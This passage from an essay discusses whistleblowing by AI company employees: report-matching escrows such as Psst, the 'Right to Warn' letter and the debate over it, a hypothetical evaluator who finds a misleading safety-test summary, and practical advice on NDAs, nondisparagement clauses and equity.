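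The number of witnesses matters a lot in the threshold model. Suppose employees have a threshold of 2 for speaking openly but only 0.5 for making a deposit, and the intermediary needs two reports.

| People who know | Warranted disclosures missed without escrow | Missed with escrow |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 84% | 100% |
| **2** | 71% | 52% |
| **3** | 60% | 23% |
| **5** | 42% | 3% |

With five witnesses, the escrow releases only about 4% of harmful disclosures, because two people have to make the same mistake before it releases one. But if only one person knows about a problem, her report will never be matched, and she may stay silent because she thinks depositing it was enough. She should decide in advance when to stop waiting, and choose a date before the harm she fears is likely to happen.

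Psst, a nonprofit, opened an encrypted online "safe" for tech and AI staff in January 2025. Users can talk to a lawyer immediately or leave their information until someone with a similar concern comes forward. AIWI's directory entry *Psst* lists the service as free and available in the United States and Britain. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* reports that Psst received about 100 requests for help in its first year, including deposits from 55 employees, among whom it had found at least one match. Most people wanted a lawyer immediately, so legal advice has apparently been more useful than matching so far.

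A new escrow normally finds few matches. Callisto, an escrow for reports of sexual assault at American colleges, matched 15% of its entries in a two-year pilot. An escrow for AI safety may match a smaller share, since a serial offender has several victims and a misreported test may have only two or three witnesses.

Depositors also have to trust the intermediary. According to TIME, one of Psst's lawyers could decrypt what people deposited, so an opponent might sue to get the key. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has since built a prototype that splits each encrypted report between several servers, which release the pieces only when enough matching reports arrive. The matching is rough because it uses company and type of issue, and two reports about "AI safety" at the same company may concern quite different problems. The lab also found a way for people to prove discreetly where they work,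 by sending an email from their work address with a unique code that looks like a grocery list.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* proposed norms for companies that would make many of these choices easier for employees. It asks advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

- **Criticism:** They will not forbid criticism about risks or hinder vested economic benefits because of it.
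- **Anonymous reporting:** They will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- **Open culture:** They will let current and former employees raise concerns with those bodies and the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
- **Confidential information:** They will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

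The letter accepts that employees should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists, but says they should remain free to go to the public until then.

Eleven of the letter's 13 signatories had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The only current employee to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic. Nanda said he had nothing specific to warn about, but thought any company trying to build such powerful AI had to earn the public's trust. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

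Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the letter's signatories offered few details. The only specific allegation in the accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. If so, the lack of detail is an example of the problem the letter described, but readers still couldn't judge how serious the hidden problems were.

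Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, supported some protection for whistleblowers but thought the letter was a serious mistake. He first objected that confidential information from AI companies can be dangerous, and that the letter would let safety staff release it whenever they saw fit. He would have preferred a narrower request that let staff discuss risks without revealing confidential material. thezvi reproduces much of his argument.

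In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a signatory who had left OpenAI, distinguishes trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions about whether a system is fair. The open-culture principle covers only the second kind. He would allow employees to disclose trade secrets only as a last resort, such as when an employee reports a concern anonymously, gets no answer for 30 days, and then talks to a reporter while revealing as little as possible. Someone who ignores the process and posts trade secrets in an angry thread would be abusing the principle.

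This answers much, but not all, of the objection. The employee still decides whether the process has failed, and a company could reply on day 29 with a promise that she considers worthless. If forty people know about the problem, the most impatient of them makes that decision. And where no adequate process exists, the letter would let people go public even if a regulator could handle the matter privately.

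Achiam also objected that AI companies had let their staff talk openly about catastrophic risk on the understanding that they kept confidential information private. If safety researchers reserve the right to reveal it, he argued, product teams will stop inviting them to meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had sought her views on launches, knowing she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. But her example concerns objections raised inside the company, and a product manager might welcome those and still avoid a researcher who could take the same objections to a newspaper.

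Jacob Hilton, another signatory, argued that without such rights the public can't tell whether companies keep their voluntary safety commitments. An employee who sees her company break a commitment may have nobody to tell except the company. Hilton is right about the problem, but a confidential channel to a competent regulator would solve most of it with less damage to trust. Saunders suggests a useful compromise in which an independent organisation could receive reports in confidence and tell the public that it has serious concerns about a company, without revealing the details.

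thezvi supports the first three principles but thinks the one on confidential information goes too far. On this view, no company would really keep such a promise, and an employee who faces a true emergency should break the rules and accept the consequences. That would deter frivolous leaks. It would also leave disclosure to people who are unusually brave or have unusually little to lose, and they are not always the people with the best judgement. thezvi does say that companies should at least not sue or blacklist someone for sounding the alarm, which seems a reasonable middle position. A company that can dismiss an employee for leaking, but can't touch her vested equity or bankrupt her, still deters carelessness.

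### What the evaluator could do

Suppose the evaluator has $600,000 in unvested equity, vesting at $50,000 a quarter, and a contract that forbids her to criticise the company. Two colleagues also saw the test results. The model and the misleading summary are already public.

She should start by asking the two colleagues what they think, since she can't infer much from their silence. Each of the three writes down how misleading they think the summary is and how much harm the weak safeguards could do, and then they compare answers. If one of them knows of a monitor that blocks the attack, she has saved herself a lot of trouble. If all three are worried, she can ask her manager in writing to correct the summary and fix the safeguards by a set date, which gives the company a fair chance to act.

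If the company refuses, her concern meets the conditions for the presumption. It is grave if the attacks could be devastating, it is about one identified test, and an agency could check it by comparing the summary with the log. Before sending anything, she should ask a lawyer which recipients the law covers and whether her contract has an exception for them. She can then report the discrepancy to an agency and offer to supply the jailbreak separately if the agency has a secure way to receive it.

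An escrow would add little here, because the three have already talked and can report together. If she had been too afraid to approach the other two, depositing a report would have been worth trying, though with only three witnesses she shouldn't wait long for a match.

The unvested equity is harder to deal with, because she will always be tempted to wait until the next $50,000 vests. She could ask herself whether she would still wait if nothing were about to vest. The three could also agree that whoever has least to lose will sign the report, and that the others will share the loss if the company dismisses that person. Reporting would then require less personal sacrifice.

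Going to the press is a much bigger step. Her nondisparagement clause and NDA would both apply, and the law would probably not protect her. Going public might still be warranted if the agency does nothing and the danger is severe, but she should reveal only that the summary is misleading, without describing the jailbreak. She may reasonably decide that the risk to her is too great.

### Before anything goes wrong

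Employees can reduce the personal risks of disclosure well before they have anything to disclose. The best time is before they accept a job, when they may have other offers and the company wants to please them. A recruit can ask to see every agreement she will have to sign, including the equity plan and any release the company will expect when she leaves, and pay an employment lawyer to read them.

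An employee should check whether her agreements ban criticism of the company, especially after she leaves, and whether her NDA allows reports to government agencies. She should also find out how she could lose vested equity. According to Hilton, OpenAI's agreements used to include a clause under which employees could lose it if the company fired them for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. OpenAI has since withdrawn the clause.

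At a private company, the rules on selling equity matter nearly as much. thezvi quotes a CNBC report that in at least two of OpenAI's tender offers, former employees could sell at most $2 million, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. A recruit who expects to need the money should ask whether the company can exclude her from a sale after she leaves.

A recruit who finds a nondisparagement clause can ask the company to delete it or exempt safety concerns. If the company says it never enforces the clause, she can ask it to put that in a document both sides sign. The company may refuse, and a junior recruit with only one offer may have to accept the clause. Several recruits who all object to the same clause have a better chance of changing it. Refusing the clause creates little risk that a recruit will later disclose something she shouldn't, because an ordinary NDA still protects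 the company's secrets.

A departing employee should not sign anything on the day she receives it. She first needs to know what she would get in return and whether she already owns it. Leopold Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI dismissed him shortly before nearly $1 million of equity was due to vest, and that it offered him the equity if he signed its exit documents. He declined. Unlike Daniel Kokotajlo, whose equity was already earned, Aschenbrenner had not yet earned what he turned down, so the offer was closer to ordinary severance pay.

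It also helps to find a lawyer early and keep a year's living expenses in cash. Psst offers AI workers free, confidential legal advice, and tells them to get in touch from a personal phone or computer because employers may be able to monitor work devices.
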